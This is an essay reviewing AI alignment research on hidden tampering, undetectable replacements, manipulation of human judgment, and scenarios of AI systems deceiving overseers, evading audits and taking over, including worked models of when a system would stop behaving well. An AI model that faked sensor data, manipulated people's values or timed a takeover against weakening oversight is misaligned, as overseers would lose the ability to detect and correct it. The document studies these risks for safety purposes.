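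Christiano replied that he had no precise definition of "no ambiguity", but that it was easy to construct cases where the fact is clear and no sequence of human actions would reveal it. He suggested imagining toy universes in which we understand exactly which features lead people to believe in diamonds, and can say whether those features are present. A computer game could work like this if it destroyed whatever was in a certain chest as soon as a player touched or looked into it. No player could ever find out whether the chest held a diamond, but the programmer could read the answer from the computer's memory.

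The reply shows that a fact can be clear even if the people affected by it can't discover it, but some real cases may be less clear than the chest. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, worried about treating a diamond's sameness as something "out there in the diamond" when it partly depends on how people define it. An optimizer might seek out cases where the details of that definition matter. If machines replace a diamond one atom at a time, for instance, people may disagree about when it stopped being the original.

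### Looking normal for the normal reason

Christiano and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by asking why things look the way they do. Under this causal-history standard, a truthful report must include whether things look normal for the normal reason. The chair usually looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05 because nothing has happened to it, but after a swap, the replacement looks the same because someone picked a good match. The claim that the chair had been there the whole time would then be false, even if the swap relied on principles no human understands.

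This remains true if someone replaces the chair one tiny piece at a time between 7:05 and 7:06. People can argue about whether the result is the same chair, but "nothing has happened to it" is still a false explanation. The standard therefore addresses part of Steiner's worry, because the model can report truthfully without settling every borderline question about identity.

For people on camera, the normal explanation is that the AI met their needs, they went on living, and working sensors recorded them. If automata have replaced them, or a kidnapper has left a double, this explanation is false even though the video may be identical. A truthful model doesn't have to explain how anyone made the double, which might involve technology people have never heard of. Christiano and colleagues would even accept "it just happened by chance", as long as the model doesn't give the normal explanation.

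The standard applies only where people already have an explanation. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with two questions that Alice asks Bob. She first asks him to pick a random number between 1 and 10, and he says "7". Nobody expects a reason beyond randomness. Christiano and colleagues would still accept "randomness" as the explanation if tiny machines in his brain had tipped him toward 7, because they treat the machines like any other detail of brain chemistry that people don't understand.

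Alice then asks Bob for the capital of France, and he says "Paris". This time people can explain the answer, because Bob knows it and is inclined to give it honestly. It would be plainly wrong to say that he answered "Paris" because he learned it in school if something had replaced the part of his brain that recalls facts with a machine that works out the answer and makes him say it. The standard covers this replacement even though Bob's words are normal. It doesn't cover the machines behind "7", so machines that steer people's thinking in ways that look random need separate treatment.

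People's explanations don't have to be scientifically correct for a model to answer truthfully in their terms. Christiano and colleagues imagine overseers who think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu. If ten people fall ill after a party, a model that knows about viruses can truthfully say that miasma was present, since the overseers use that word for whatever causes such outbreaks. If someone had instead poisoned the people on the guest list, the pattern of illness would be the same, but miasma would be the wrong answer. Christiano and colleagues admit that the boundary is fuzzier here because the overseers' theory is so inaccurate.

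When it is unclear whether something counts as the real thing, one proposal is to ask about its history. For example, an AI might assemble a strawberry from individual atoms, and people might disagree about whether it is really a strawberry. Unlike the assembled strawberry, an ordinary one came from a plant, which grew from a seed, which came from another plant, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual and that nobody doubts was a strawberry plant.

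If a fake is permanent, the predictor may also stop tracking the original. It represents the real diamond because doing so helps it predict the camera footage. If every sensor will show a simulated room forever, the real diamond no longer affects anything the predictor has to predict. *Is ELK enough?* describes a predictor that saves computation by dropping the real diamond and using the same internal variable for the simulated one. Even a direct translator would then answer that the diamond is in the vault, whatever had happened to the real one. A temporary fake is easier to expose in this respect, because if the screen will rip next week, the predictor still needs to represent what is behind it.

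Asking what causes the sensor readings helps. The predictor can stop tracking the real diamond only because it has predicted that the sensors will never show the real room again, so a direct translator should report that the sensors have been tampered with, even if it gives the wrong answer about the diamond. But *Is ELK enough?* also considers a plan that creates a second AI, smarter than the predictor. The predictor can't predict what that AI will do, only that the cameras will keep showing a diamond, much as a chess player can expect to lose to Magnus Carlsen without knowing his moves. The predictor may then have no record of tampering for the translator to report, so the overseers would have to ask whether the plan creates an AI that could tamper with the sensors.

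There might be many more cases like these, each needing a different question. In the discussion, another participant pointed out that the planner, the part of the system that chose the plan, might know more than the predictor. If the two share most of their computation, the reporter can draw on what both know. The author agreed that the examples wouldn't really apply to such a system, and concluded that they are a problem mainly when the reporter can't access the planner.

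### Who does the extra work?

A copy doesn't look like the original by accident. Christiano and colleagues observe that when the normal causes are missing, things can still look normal, "but only because someone somewhere did additional work". A video placed in front of a camera could show almost anything, so it shows people going about their usual business only if someone tried hard to make it do so. Likewise, machines that controlled a person's neurons could produce a much wider range of behaviour than the person's habits would.

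If nobody is trying to produce a double, a convincing one is extraordinarily rare. Suppose a person has a one-in-a-million chance each year of being accidentally replaced by a human-shaped object, and one such object in a billion happens to look and act like that person. The chance of a convincing accidental double is then one in 10¹⁵ a year. Seeing a neighbour behave normally is therefore overwhelming evidence that no such accident has happened.

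Seeing a neighbour behave normally does almost nothing to rule out a swap if whoever makes the double wants it to pass, because nearly every such double would look right. If the chance of a deliberate swap was one in a million before anyone looked, it is still about one in a million afterwards. People can still be confident that their neighbours are real, but only because they have good reason to think that nobody is both able and willing to replace them.

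An AI system scored on appearances might do the extra work of making perfect copies, because its score rewards looking normal. Whether it does depends on how well the real people would score. If they are healthy and look it, perfect copies would score no higher and would take a lot of work to make, so a system that saves effort would leave the people alone. The extra work then protects people even from an optimizer, just as the complexity of the simulated vault protects the diamond when guarding it already gets the maximum score.

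The protection weakens when looking after the real people doesn't reliably produce a good picture, so the AI has the strongest incentive to replace the people who are hardest to help. Suppose an AI runs a nursing home and earns 1 point for each resident who looks well on video at the end of the year. With the best possible care, a frail resident has an 80% chance of looking well, so caring for her earns the AI 0.8 points on average. A perfect double always looks well and earns 1 point. If the AI loses c more points by providing the double than by providing real care, it gains from replacing her whenever c is below 0.2. For a robust resident with a 99% chance of looking well, c would have to be below 0.01.

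Convincing doubles take extra work to make, so they rarely arise by chance, but an optimizer may still make one if the gain outweighs the work. The amount of work also depends on how long the double has to last. Someone who swaps a chair has to find a good match only once, because the new chair then behaves like a chair without further help. A mechanical double of a woman would have to answer every question her husband thinks of for the next forty years. An exact biological copy could do that unaided, but making one would take technology far beyond anything needed to match a chair. A double that only has to survive one video call before the evaluators give their score is much easier to make, so the difficulty of making doubles protects people far better against forever-undetectable replacement than against a swap they discover later.

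The work of making a copy may also be easier to detect than any flaw in the finished copy. To predict that a copy will pass for the original, a planner probably has to represent the steps that make it match. Some researchers therefore look inside the model for abnormal causes, which may be visible even when the copy is perfect.

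## Invisible influences on human judgment: must a serious harm have consequences people understand?

The machines that tipped Bob toward "7" fall outside the causal-history standard, because people already attribute his choice to randomness. Changing one random number does little harm. But similar machines could tip thousands of small events in the brains of people deciding what to do with their future, and people would attribute each of those events to randomness too.

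Christiano took up this problem in 2021, before the SmartVault report. An AI system may describe the world in far more detail than people do, so a truthful answer in human terms has to leave things out. Suppose an AI's plan involves tiny machines that people have no concept of. An account in human terms might show people in control of events, while computers built from those machines actually determine what happens.

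Christiano first expected this to be a severe problem. After more thought, he decided it was probably manageable unless something else went wrong first, though he stressed that he wasn't confident. He reasoned that an event people can't understand does serious damage only through consequences they can understand.

### From brain events to paperclips

The argument starts from what people need an AI to protect: their safety, their ability to think and talk things over without interference, and their future options. They don't yet have to understand everything the AI does. If their thinking goes well, they will eventually learn about the machines and can then judge whether they are really in control.

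To ruin this plan, the machines must hurt people or spoil their thinking. An injury is easy to describe in human terms, and Christiano argued that spoiled thinking is too. In his example, the machines slightly bias brain events that people consider random, so that people eventually choose to make as many paperclips as possible. An AI that understands the bias can report, without explaining how the machines work, that these events are biased toward making paperclips. Anyone who trusted their own thinking partly because they believed those events were random then has a reason to stop trusting it.

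Suppose, for illustration, that a person's final opinion of paperclips depends on 10,000 brain events, each equally likely to push for or against, and that the opinion follows the majority. If the machines raise the chance of a push in favour to 51%, the person ends up favouring paperclips about 98% of the time instead of half. A tally of the events would then show, on average, 5,100 pushes in favour instead of 5,000. That excess is two standard deviations, and chance alone would produce one at least that large only about 2% of the time. Pooling the tallies of ten people influenced this way raises the expected excess to more than six standard deviations. A bias spread over many events therefore can't reliably change the outcome without also showing up in the tally.

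But the overseers can make this tally only if they know which way each event pushes. Otherwise they have a long list of firing neurons with no obvious pattern. If a single event determines the outcome, the machines need to change only that one, and one event going one way isn't evidence of anything. In both cases, people depend on what the AI knows about the events.

Christiano considered two ways the AI might not know enough. First, it might look only a few weeks ahead, while the damage takes decades to appear. He argued that an AI that uses the machines to cause trouble, or that could prevent it, must reason at least abstractly about their long-term effects, and that people need an honest version of that reasoning. Second, the computers built out of tiny machines might do the reasoning. The AI would then have to understand in general terms why those computers produce such effects, or simulate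 what they compute, and either would give an honest reporter something to translate. He granted that getting at this knowledge might be a serious alignment problem, but he thought it was separate from the gap between the AI's concepts and people's.

These replies work best when something plans the harm. Training on scores that are given quickly can't select for an effect that takes decades, but it could produce one as a by-product, just as a factory can pollute a river without anyone working out what happens to the fish. In that case, no part of the system has to contain the reasoning that Christiano hoped to translate.

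### Staying as capable as the AI

Christiano's conclusion holds only as long as people are otherwise competitive with their AI. By "people" he meant people working with trustworthy AI systems. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) had stated this condition more generally. Whatever strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people must have an analogous strategy that would win them a similar amount of flexible influence.

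In the comments, Wei Dai objected that people may be unable to understand a complex or subtle strategy, and so unable to copy it. An AI that respects its users' mistakes would then lose to one that doesn't. Christiano answered that users can ask for influence they can use later and leave the AI to work out which resources provide it, so they don't have to choose the strategy themselves.

That answer is more convincing for money or computing power than for human judgment. An AI can count the money it has made for its owner, but to protect the owner from bad persuasion it has to tell bad persuasion from good. Christiano thought that recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. If an attacker drafts many messages and sends the one most likely to convert the target, an equally capable defender can predict the conversion just as well. But sound arguments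 also convert people, so predicting conversion isn't enough to identify manipulation, and the defender can't see the drafts that the attacker knows would have failed.

Overseers who score an AI only by watching videos and reading logs don't meet Christiano's condition, so his argument gives them no reason to think that hidden influences are harmless or that training would avoid them. It does suggest that if researchers can build a model that answers honestly in human terms, the model may not also have to teach people about every strange thing it knows.

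### The ten-second advertisement

Christiano and colleagues describe a paperclip advertisement whose influence even an honest reporter might not mention. A brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain more paperclips has chosen the ten-second advertisement. Someone watches it, and five years later decides that paperclips are great and devotes their time to making them. The viewer can look back over those years without finding anything wrong. A virus that subtly alters people's values while causing few immediate symptoms would have the same effect.

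The causal-history standard doesn't help, because people have no ordinary explanation for why one advertisement rather than another leads to a particular train of thought five years later. They treat most of this influence as noise, and the reporter can't distinguish noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand.

The advertisement does have a consequence that people understand, since anyone can see what it means to spend a life making paperclips. But by the time this happens, the person best placed to object approves of it. Christiano's principle therefore also needs to require that someone whom the influence hasn't changed gets to judge the consequence.

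A single advertisement this powerful may not exist. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues on evolutionary grounds that there shouldn't be easy ways for an untrusted party to manipulate a person, and adds that people have probably exaggerated the effects of persuasion on social media. But weaker influences that people don't notice do exist. In two experiments with 2,582 participants, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* had people write about public questions with an assistant whose autocomplete suggestions favoured one side. The questions included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes moved toward the assistant's position, and most participants noticed neither the bias nor its effect. Warning people about the bias, before or afterwards,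 didn't reduce the effect.

The researchers surveyed attitudes after the writing task, so the experiments can't show whether the change would last five years. Ten seconds of exposure also did not cause the change. But the researchers could measure the influence across a group that included participants who could not detect it in themselves.

### Comparing futures that look equally good

Christiano and colleagues propose using such comparisons against the marketer. Before anything airs, the viewer has no strong preference among the advertisements that might be shown, and would trust the future selves who saw them about equally. The AI predicts what each future self would conclude. If nearly all of them think that a world of paperclips is bad, the AI should distrust the one who disagrees. Nobody has to find out how the advertisement works, or even that it was manipulative.

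Suppose, for illustration, that a person could see any one of 1,000 advertisements, and that only the one the marketer chooses would lead them to approve of paperclips. Each advertisement produces a different future self, who rates a plan to make paperclips as 1 for good or −1 for bad. An AI that asks only the self who saw the marketer's advertisement gets a rating of 1 and goes ahead, while an AI that averages the ratings of all 1,000 possible selves gets (1 − 999)/1,000 = −0.998 and doesn't.

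The ratings need a limit, because otherwise one fanatic could outweigh everyone else. If the converted self answered 10,000 while the 999 sensible people still answered −1, the average would be about 9.

The comparison also gives evidence that someone is interfering. Suppose the viewer initially sees a 1% chance that a paperclip enthusiast is choosing the advertisement and a 99% chance that it is picked at random. The enthusiast would certainly pick the one exceptional advertisement, while a random pick would select it once in 1,000 times. If that advertisement appears, the probability that an enthusiast chose it rises to about 91%.

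The result depends on which futures the AI compares. If it considers only the different things it could do itself, such as dimming the lights or ordering dinner, the marketer's advertisement would air in all 1,000 futures. All 1,000 future selves would love paperclips, and the comparison would lead the AI to endorse them. The AI must therefore also consider what the marketer could have done instead, but it may know only that a clever opponent exists and be unable to list the opponent's options. Christiano and colleagues hope that the abstract reasoning an AI uses to predict the effects of the opponent's plan will also let it predict the alternatives. They call this plausible but far from certain, and they think it may remain an open problem even if someone finds a way to get honest answers from models.

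The owner's own AI could also be the manipulator. Making its owner rich in a competitive economy may be much harder than making its owner delighted with very little. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose that people in one possible future judge what happens in another. The AI then gains nothing by talking its owner into contentment, because the owner isn't the judge. The proposal leaves several complications unsettled, including that the judges may have different preferences from anyone in the future they are judging.

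Distrusting outliers can also mean rejecting correct conclusions. Imagine that a student in a society that keeps slaves might read any of 1,000 books, and only one contains an argument good enough to turn a reader against slavery. The student who reads it is as much of an outlier as the viewer who loves paperclips. An AI that averaged over the possible readers would discard the one correct conclusion along with the manipulated ones, unless it had some further reason to trust the argument.

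### A trial on simulated users

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes changed depending on what a recommender system offered them. A recommender trained to maximize long-term engagement pushed most users toward one narrow set of tastes, where their choices were easier to predict. The researchers then trained another version that also had to offer items users would have valued with their original tastes, and with the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations, which stood in for having no recommender.

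The table gives the total value of the items users chose, judged by three different sets of tastes.

| Recommender | Tastes users ended up with along the way | Original tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only for engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Trained with the comparisons | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first recommender looks better when judged by the preferences users have after it has changed them, but worse than useless by the preferences they had before or might have had otherwise. Including the comparisons reduced engagement by about 30%. The method also worked when the researchers trained the recommender on a model of users learned from past choices, without direct access to the simulated users.

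The large gains in the last two columns are unsurprising, since training rewarded them directly. The researchers also designed the simulation so that manipulation would benefit a recommender, and real people's tastes change in more complicated ways. The trial shows that a system can act on such a comparison without an explanation of why an influence works, at least when it can predict how people would otherwise have changed.

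Even a perfect prediction would not settle which influences are acceptable. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways to define a good outcome when an AI can change what people want. All eight either allow undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. If an AI serves the preferences people would have developed without it, it gives up on helping them become wiser than they would have been, and it can still harm them. In one example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. He would keep that ambition without the AI, so an AI that serves it pushes him into poetry and makes him miserable.

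The researchers also considered a much stricter rule, under which an AI may act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. This rule would stop the marketer's plan, because 999 future selves object. But the one converted self could veto any plan that left the world with fewer paperclips. In some of the paper's examples, doing nothing is the only policy the rule allows.

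### When normal air is the exception

Christiano and colleagues raise a difficulty with their own remedy. Suppose people reason well only in air of roughly the usual composition and pressure. In slightly different air they feel fine, but their thinking goes wrong so slowly that an outside observer sees nothing obviously amiss. If an AI compared 1,000 possible atmospheres and found that people reached strange conclusions in 990 of them, ordinary air would be the exception, and the rule that rejected the paperclip advertisement would also reject the air people need to reason well.

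Their answer is to treat the average as a presumption that good arguments can overturn. One such argument is that a particular condition is the closest to those under which people evolved and have lived. This argument favors ordinary air over the other mixtures. It doesn't favor the marketer's advertisement, which resembles past advertisements no more than the other 999 do. Christiano and colleagues reject the argument that a condition deserves trust because it would occur by default, since the default may include other people's attempts at manipulation.

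The AI doesn't have to know why unfamiliar air would be harmful. It can keep people in conditions they are used to, shield them from some changes, or agree with other AIs to make changes slowly. Christiano and colleagues expect fairly simple reasoning to be enough at first, because this case has no adversary like the marketer trying to outwit people. They regard the problem more as a general hazard of rapid technological change than as a failure of alignment.

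Lead poisoning suggests that a serious harm may be harder to notice than it sounds. *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children* describes how American health officials in the 1970s set their level of concern at 60 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, around the point where visible symptoms typically begin. In 1979, researchers found that among children without such symptoms, those with more lead in their teeth did worse on measures of intelligence and behaviour. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* reports an estimate that leaded petrol lowered the IQ of the living American population by a total of about 824 million points, or between two and three points per person, which is too few for a doctor to notice in any one child.

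Air containing lead was normal for someone born in 1965. A rule that favours familiar conditions therefore needs a baseline much older than one lifetime, or it will protect whatever harm people have grown used to. Researchers detected the harm from lead late, and they found it because some children had absorbed less lead than others. If everyone had absorbed the same amount, researchers would have had no healthier group for comparison. An AI that can predict how people would think under conditions nobody has experienced might provide the missing comparison, but people would have to trust its predictions.

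### Harms that never reach anyone's judgment

Christiano's argument takes people's undisturbed thinking as the standard. If people think freely for a century and still reach a terrible conclusion, the argument gives no grounds for rejecting it. Christiano and colleagues accept this. In their scheme, people decide whom to trust with later decisions, usually their near-future selves, who then do the same. Small errors could build up along the chain, but the researchers point out that people run the same risk whenever they make choices that shape who they will be tomorrow.

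A larger gap concerns harm to anything other than people, which can be easy to understand without ever affecting the people who would understand it. Suppose an AI mines a distant moon and destroys living creatures under its ice before anyone has looked there. Anyone who heard about the creatures would understand the loss at once, but people remain safe, their thinking is undisturbed, and they have more metal than before.

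Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether an alien form of life matters morally might require concepts people don't yet have, and they would leave such questions to wiser people in the future. That works only if the creatures, or some record of them, survive until those people ask. If the mining also destroys every trace, the harm is forever-undetectable.

Such a harm would also be much easier to bring about than a perfect double or a camera that permanently shows a false scene. A double takes extra work because someone is looking at the person it replaces. Nobody is looking under the ice, so the AI has nothing to fake. It only has to skip a survey that would have taken time and fuel and earned no points, like the cleaning robot that skips the kitchen. The usual reason for thinking forever-undetectable harms are hard to bring about therefore doesn't apply to places people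 never examine.

An honest model could close part of this gap if overseers thought to ask, before approving a plan, whether it would destroy any life that nobody has studied. They would also need to care about the answer even though it would never affect them, and have the power to stop the plan. People can lose that power while still thinking clearly and asking good questions, if the institutions that are supposed to act on their decisions stop doing so.

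## Institutions that still look intact: takeovers that people never notice, or notice too late

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes one way this could happen. Military leaders issue an order and find that their largely automated forces ignore it. They panic and order a response, but it depends on the same machinery and may fail in the same way. The leaders still have their rank and their offices. They may have lost control years earlier without knowing it, because they had never given an order that the machines would ignore.

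This kind of loss is easier to bring about than replacing people with perfect copies. A woman's double has to convince the husband who sees her every day, but a ministry can keep its building and officials while people's decisions stop affecting what happens next. Most people check whether their decisions have an effect only when they need them to.

### When people get only what they can measure

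The slower of the essay's two scenarios starts from the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would move society in the direction he wants is harder, because no quick result shows whether the help worked. Machine learning widens the gap because it can search an enormous number of strategies for any goal that can be measured.

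The systems in this scenario optimize proxies such as profit, reported crime and wealth on paper. This works well at first, but the proxies later stop tracking what people care about. A police force that tries to reduce complaints and make residents feel safe may begin by preventing crime, and later find that hiding its failures and discouraging complaints works better. Investors own increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, while their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

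Early on, people notice these distortions and correct them with better measures and new rules. As the economy gets more complicated, they can no longer do this themselves, so they leave it to automated systems that also pursue measurable goals. Many people sense that something is wrong, but people really are getting richer, and there are legitimate arguments about whether the machines' long-term aims are much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. A country that tries to slow this process soon falls behind economically and militarily. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when most people agree that things have gone badly wrong.

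This scenario involves plenty of deception, but no single illusion has to last. The police force only has to keep this year's failures out of this year's statistics, and a researcher could still expose it by asking a sample of residents whether anyone had robbed them. But people lose the power to act on such a finding, because many systems, each pursuing its own simple measure, oppose any large reform.

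### Systems that behave well until they no longer have to

The essay's faster scenario involves systems that try to increase their own influence, as a corrupt bureaucrat or a company obsessed with growth might. Training wouldn't remove a capable system like this, because scoring well is a good way to gain influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such a system. Many goals could lead a system to seek influence, whereas few would match what its designers intended. But training modifies successful systems gradually, so it might find roughly the right behaviour before any system is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. On balance, he finds it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would appear by default.

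For a long time, people see AI systems providing useful services and sensible policy advice. Occasionally a system fails visibly, as when an automated company disappears with its customers' money. People broadly understand the danger but can't tell how big it is, and prevention is expensive, so they wait for a clearer warning. If they are good at stopping small failures, they may never see the medium-sized failure that would serve as that warning.

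The incentives of influence-seeking systems change once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. Christiano expects that moment to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. The systems then stop cooperating, which probably causes a great deal of obvious destruction. The concealment has to last only until that point, just as the lie about the television had to last only until the customer gave a rating.

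### A world with no reports of trouble

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) comes closer to describing a camera that permanently shows a false picture. The AI systems in the story optimize how good things look to people in hindsight, after audits and with the help of many sensors. Christiano didn't offer the story as his best guess, since it assumes that alignment is harder and society handles AI more competently than he expects. He placed it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count.

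The scenario begins with a boom people can understand. Automated firms build factories, power plants and solar farms, and investors rush to buy in. After a while, nobody can judge a factory design or an argument for an investment, so people judge by results. Their accounts grow, the products sell, and the cities stay safe in war games.

Some of these results turn out to be false. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In one war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city as long as the enemy also corrupts the city's communications, so that everything seems fine from outside. People respond sensibly by penalizing systems when a fraud comes to light later, auditing the auditors and installing a hundred more cameras. The systems learn to avoid anything that would look suspicious a year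 later. This is much like hindsight feedback for the shopping assistant, applied to a whole economy, and it works for a long time.

Gradually, though, machines take over building the sensors and running the checks. People train watchdog systems to warn them about hidden dangers, but these systems can always produce a frightening story, and eventually nobody can tell the real stories from the false ones. Auditors trained to be sceptical always report a problem they can't demonstrate in terms people understand, while other auditors report none. Someone who takes a factory apart finds incomprehensible components and can't tell whether it makes widgets or weapons. Meanwhile, people are healthier and happier in every way they can measure. They could still shut everything down for part of this period, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant.

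Then the systems for detecting problems fail completely. Machines insert vulnerabilities into the sensors or destroy them too quickly for anyone to see. They seize the data centres, replace the training data with images of good news, and stop or kill people who try to intervene, and none of this ever appears in a report.

In the story, the reports stay perfect forever, but people need not be fooled, and the experts aren't even surprised. A survivor who looked out of the window could see what had happened. For that person, the harm is detected late, and the permanent illusion exists only in the data. This ending is much easier to reach than one where a boxed SmartVault has to deceive every visitor, because once the machines can keep visitors out, it doesn't matter what a visitor would see.

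The hard part comes earlier, when people could still stop the plan. A reader asked Christiano why no security system would earn a large reward by exposing it. He agreed that people would train some systems to explain such risks, and concluded that the plan can't look clearly bad even to people who have been told every catch. It might rely on tiny machines, or on interactions between computer systems that people can't simulate. He called this one of the big ways the story is more pessimistic than his usual view. The takeover in the story therefore depends mostly on plans that people can't understand, and less on secrecy than the ending suggests.

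The systems also don't have to conspire. Christiano imagined them constantly competing in ordinary ways, like the marketing systems of rival burger chains. If many of them would do well in a world where the reports are always good, each will tend to push toward it.

### Losing influence without a plot

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if every AI system did what its owner asked. The systems would optimize whatever markets, governments and audiences already reward. People steer these institutions partly through deliberate choices, such as votes and purchases, but they also benefit from being needed. A government that relies on its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army has reason to educate them and give them a say. States funded by oil revenue have less reason to. A state that ran on AI labour would be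 in a similar position, and it might not need human soldiers or police either.

The early stages look good. Wages and salaries have made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. Workers who judged the situation by their pay would think things were going well until quite late. Governments might provide better services and reduce crime. Elections would continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

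In the milder outcome, people stay rich and lose only their say over where society goes. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities. Everyone would notice that, but by then they would have little bargaining power left.

Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice the process and coordinate to stop it, and they mostly explain why coordination would be hard. A government that taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income repairs part of the economic damage, but its citizens then depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Companies that gain from automation can also use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion.

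Noticing this kind of takeover is the easier half of the problem. The researchers propose tracking the share of GDP that goes to AI, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. These measurements are useful because a disempowered society might have the same growth rate as a healthy one, but would differ in who earns the money and who makes the decisions. The researchers admit that they don't yet know how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, but the evidence exists, and the difficulty is in interpreting it.

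People who read the evidence correctly might also have waited too long. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined that people had delegated their work to 100 billion AI employees. He argued that this would be nearly impossible to roll back, because almost no one doing anything in the world, AI systems included, would want it reversed.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds the scenario implausibly calm. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow things down, and that they treat society as a passive recipient of technology. People have often organized against machines that threatened them. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers have already gone on strike over AI. Many of the workers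 now at risk are highly skilled and may organize better than the weavers did. Jedlička also expects the United States, Europe and China to adopt AI at different speeds, which makes a single worldwide slide less likely.

Jedlička is right that open conflict deserves more attention than the paper gives it, and uneven adoption of AI would help people notice disempowerment. A country that kept human judges and civil servants for longer would serve as a comparison, as children who had absorbed less lead did for researchers. But the weavers rebelled because they were losing their livelihoods, and the milder form of disempowerment may arrive while incomes are rising. Power looms also spread even though the weavers knew exactly what was happening to them, and Jedlička grants that the direct impact of these revolts was often short-lived.

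### How long do appearances have to last?

The scenarios differ more in how long the concealment must last than in how badly they end.

| Scenario | What the systems optimize | When people could notice | How long appearances must last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting measures | Profit, reported crime and similar stand-ins | Throughout, though they may never agree | No single illusion has to last |
| Influence-seeking systems | Their own influence | From small early failures, then from the disaster itself | Until people can no longer recover |
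| Perfect reports | How things look in hindsight | From early frauds, then from the takeover itself | Forever in the data, but for people only until the takeover |
| Gradual disempowerment | Whatever markets, states and audiences reward | Throughout, from economic and political statistics | Nothing has to stay hidden |

How long a system keeps up appearances depends largely on whether it seeks approval or power. A system that seeks approval values next year's good report as well as this year's, so it has reason to keep up appearances indefinitely. A system that seeks power has reason to do so only while people could otherwise stop it.

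Suppose that such a system loses 1 unit for each month it looks harmless, that it would lose 1,000 units if people stopped it, and that it can choose when to act against them. People start with a 50% chance of stopping it if it acts, and this chance halves every month as they hand over more work. The system gains from waiting another month if doing so lowers the chance by more than 0.1 percentage points. It therefore behaves well for eight months, then acts against people when their chance of stopping it is about 0.2%. An approval-seeking system would keep producing good reports from the ninth month on.

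For those eight months, the two systems and an honest one may all leave exactly the same record. People can't tell them apart by collecting a longer record of good behaviour, because the date of the change depends on when people lose the ability to respond.

Better sensors directly affect a system whose goal is to make the sensors show good news, but they do much less about one that only needs to stay out of trouble until it is secure. Christiano made this point in an appendix to the 2021 story, where he also described a system whose only goal concerns the data entering its own training. Such a system could ignore the world's cameras and seize only the computers it runs on. He expected both alternatives to go wrong somewhat earlier than the version with perfect reports.

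Even a system that seeks approval has no reason to deceive people permanently if it can write the approval data itself. A forever-undetectable takeover requires a system that needs the continued approval of living people who are free to investigate. These scenarios don't rule out such a system, but none of them depends on one.

### Why stronger checks can fail all at once

Adding checks after every discovered fraud makes tampering harder and also changes when it appears. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* warns that if people respond to each failure by strengthening their measurements, AI systems may behave well for a long time, then suddenly and disastrously take control from people. This danger arises if tampering is still easier than achieving the goal, which is the reachability question from the guarded diamond.

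In the earlier example, where a misleading act gains 1 point and discovery loses 5, the act pays off only if the chance of discovery is below 20%. With a single check, a system gains by cheating once it can fool that check more than 80% of the time. With ten independent checks, it must fool each one about 97.8% of the time, and with a hundred, about 99.8%. If its skill improves steadily, the system behaves well for much longer under a hundred checks than under one. But its record looks equally clean whether it could fool each of the hundred checks 50% of the time or 99.7% of the time, and soon after that second point cheating becomes the better choice.

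Overseers still get some warning in this example, since they catch about a fifth of the first attempts that are worth making. Harsher penalties remove most of that warning. If the penalty for discovery is 100 points, the system holds back until the chance of discovery is below 1%, and overseers catch fewer than one in a hundred of its attempts. The penalties prevent a lot of cheating in the meantime, but they also make a year with no detected cheating harder to interpret, because the systems could be honest or just not yet good enough at avoiding detection to cheat.

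ARC gives reasons to think that hardening could still help a great deal. In the modern world, it would be "kind of insane" to imagine a human rebellion that succeeded without leaving any trace. Trustworthy AI systems could help people design sensors and find their weaknesses. Overseers only have to decide whether a given set of actions and observations might involve tampering, rather than build a sensor that reliably detects a robot revolt, and they can reject anything that looks even slightly odd. Many of the most worrying plans involve building another AI to do the tampering, and overseers can watch closely for that.

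ARC also notes that if a sensor reading means whatever ends up in a dataset, any successful revolt is undetectable by definition, because the winners can erase the evidence afterwards, as they do in Christiano's story. It also worries about a world where the most capable systems would all tamper if they could, and only the balance of physical power prevents them. One mistaken assumption or outside shock might upset that balance.

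### Wouldn't somebody notice?

Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely about risks from advanced AI, expects people to get used to AI doing whatever they ask well, and working better and faster the less they supervise it. He expects that they will almost never *see* a downside, and he stressed the word "see" because there may still be one.

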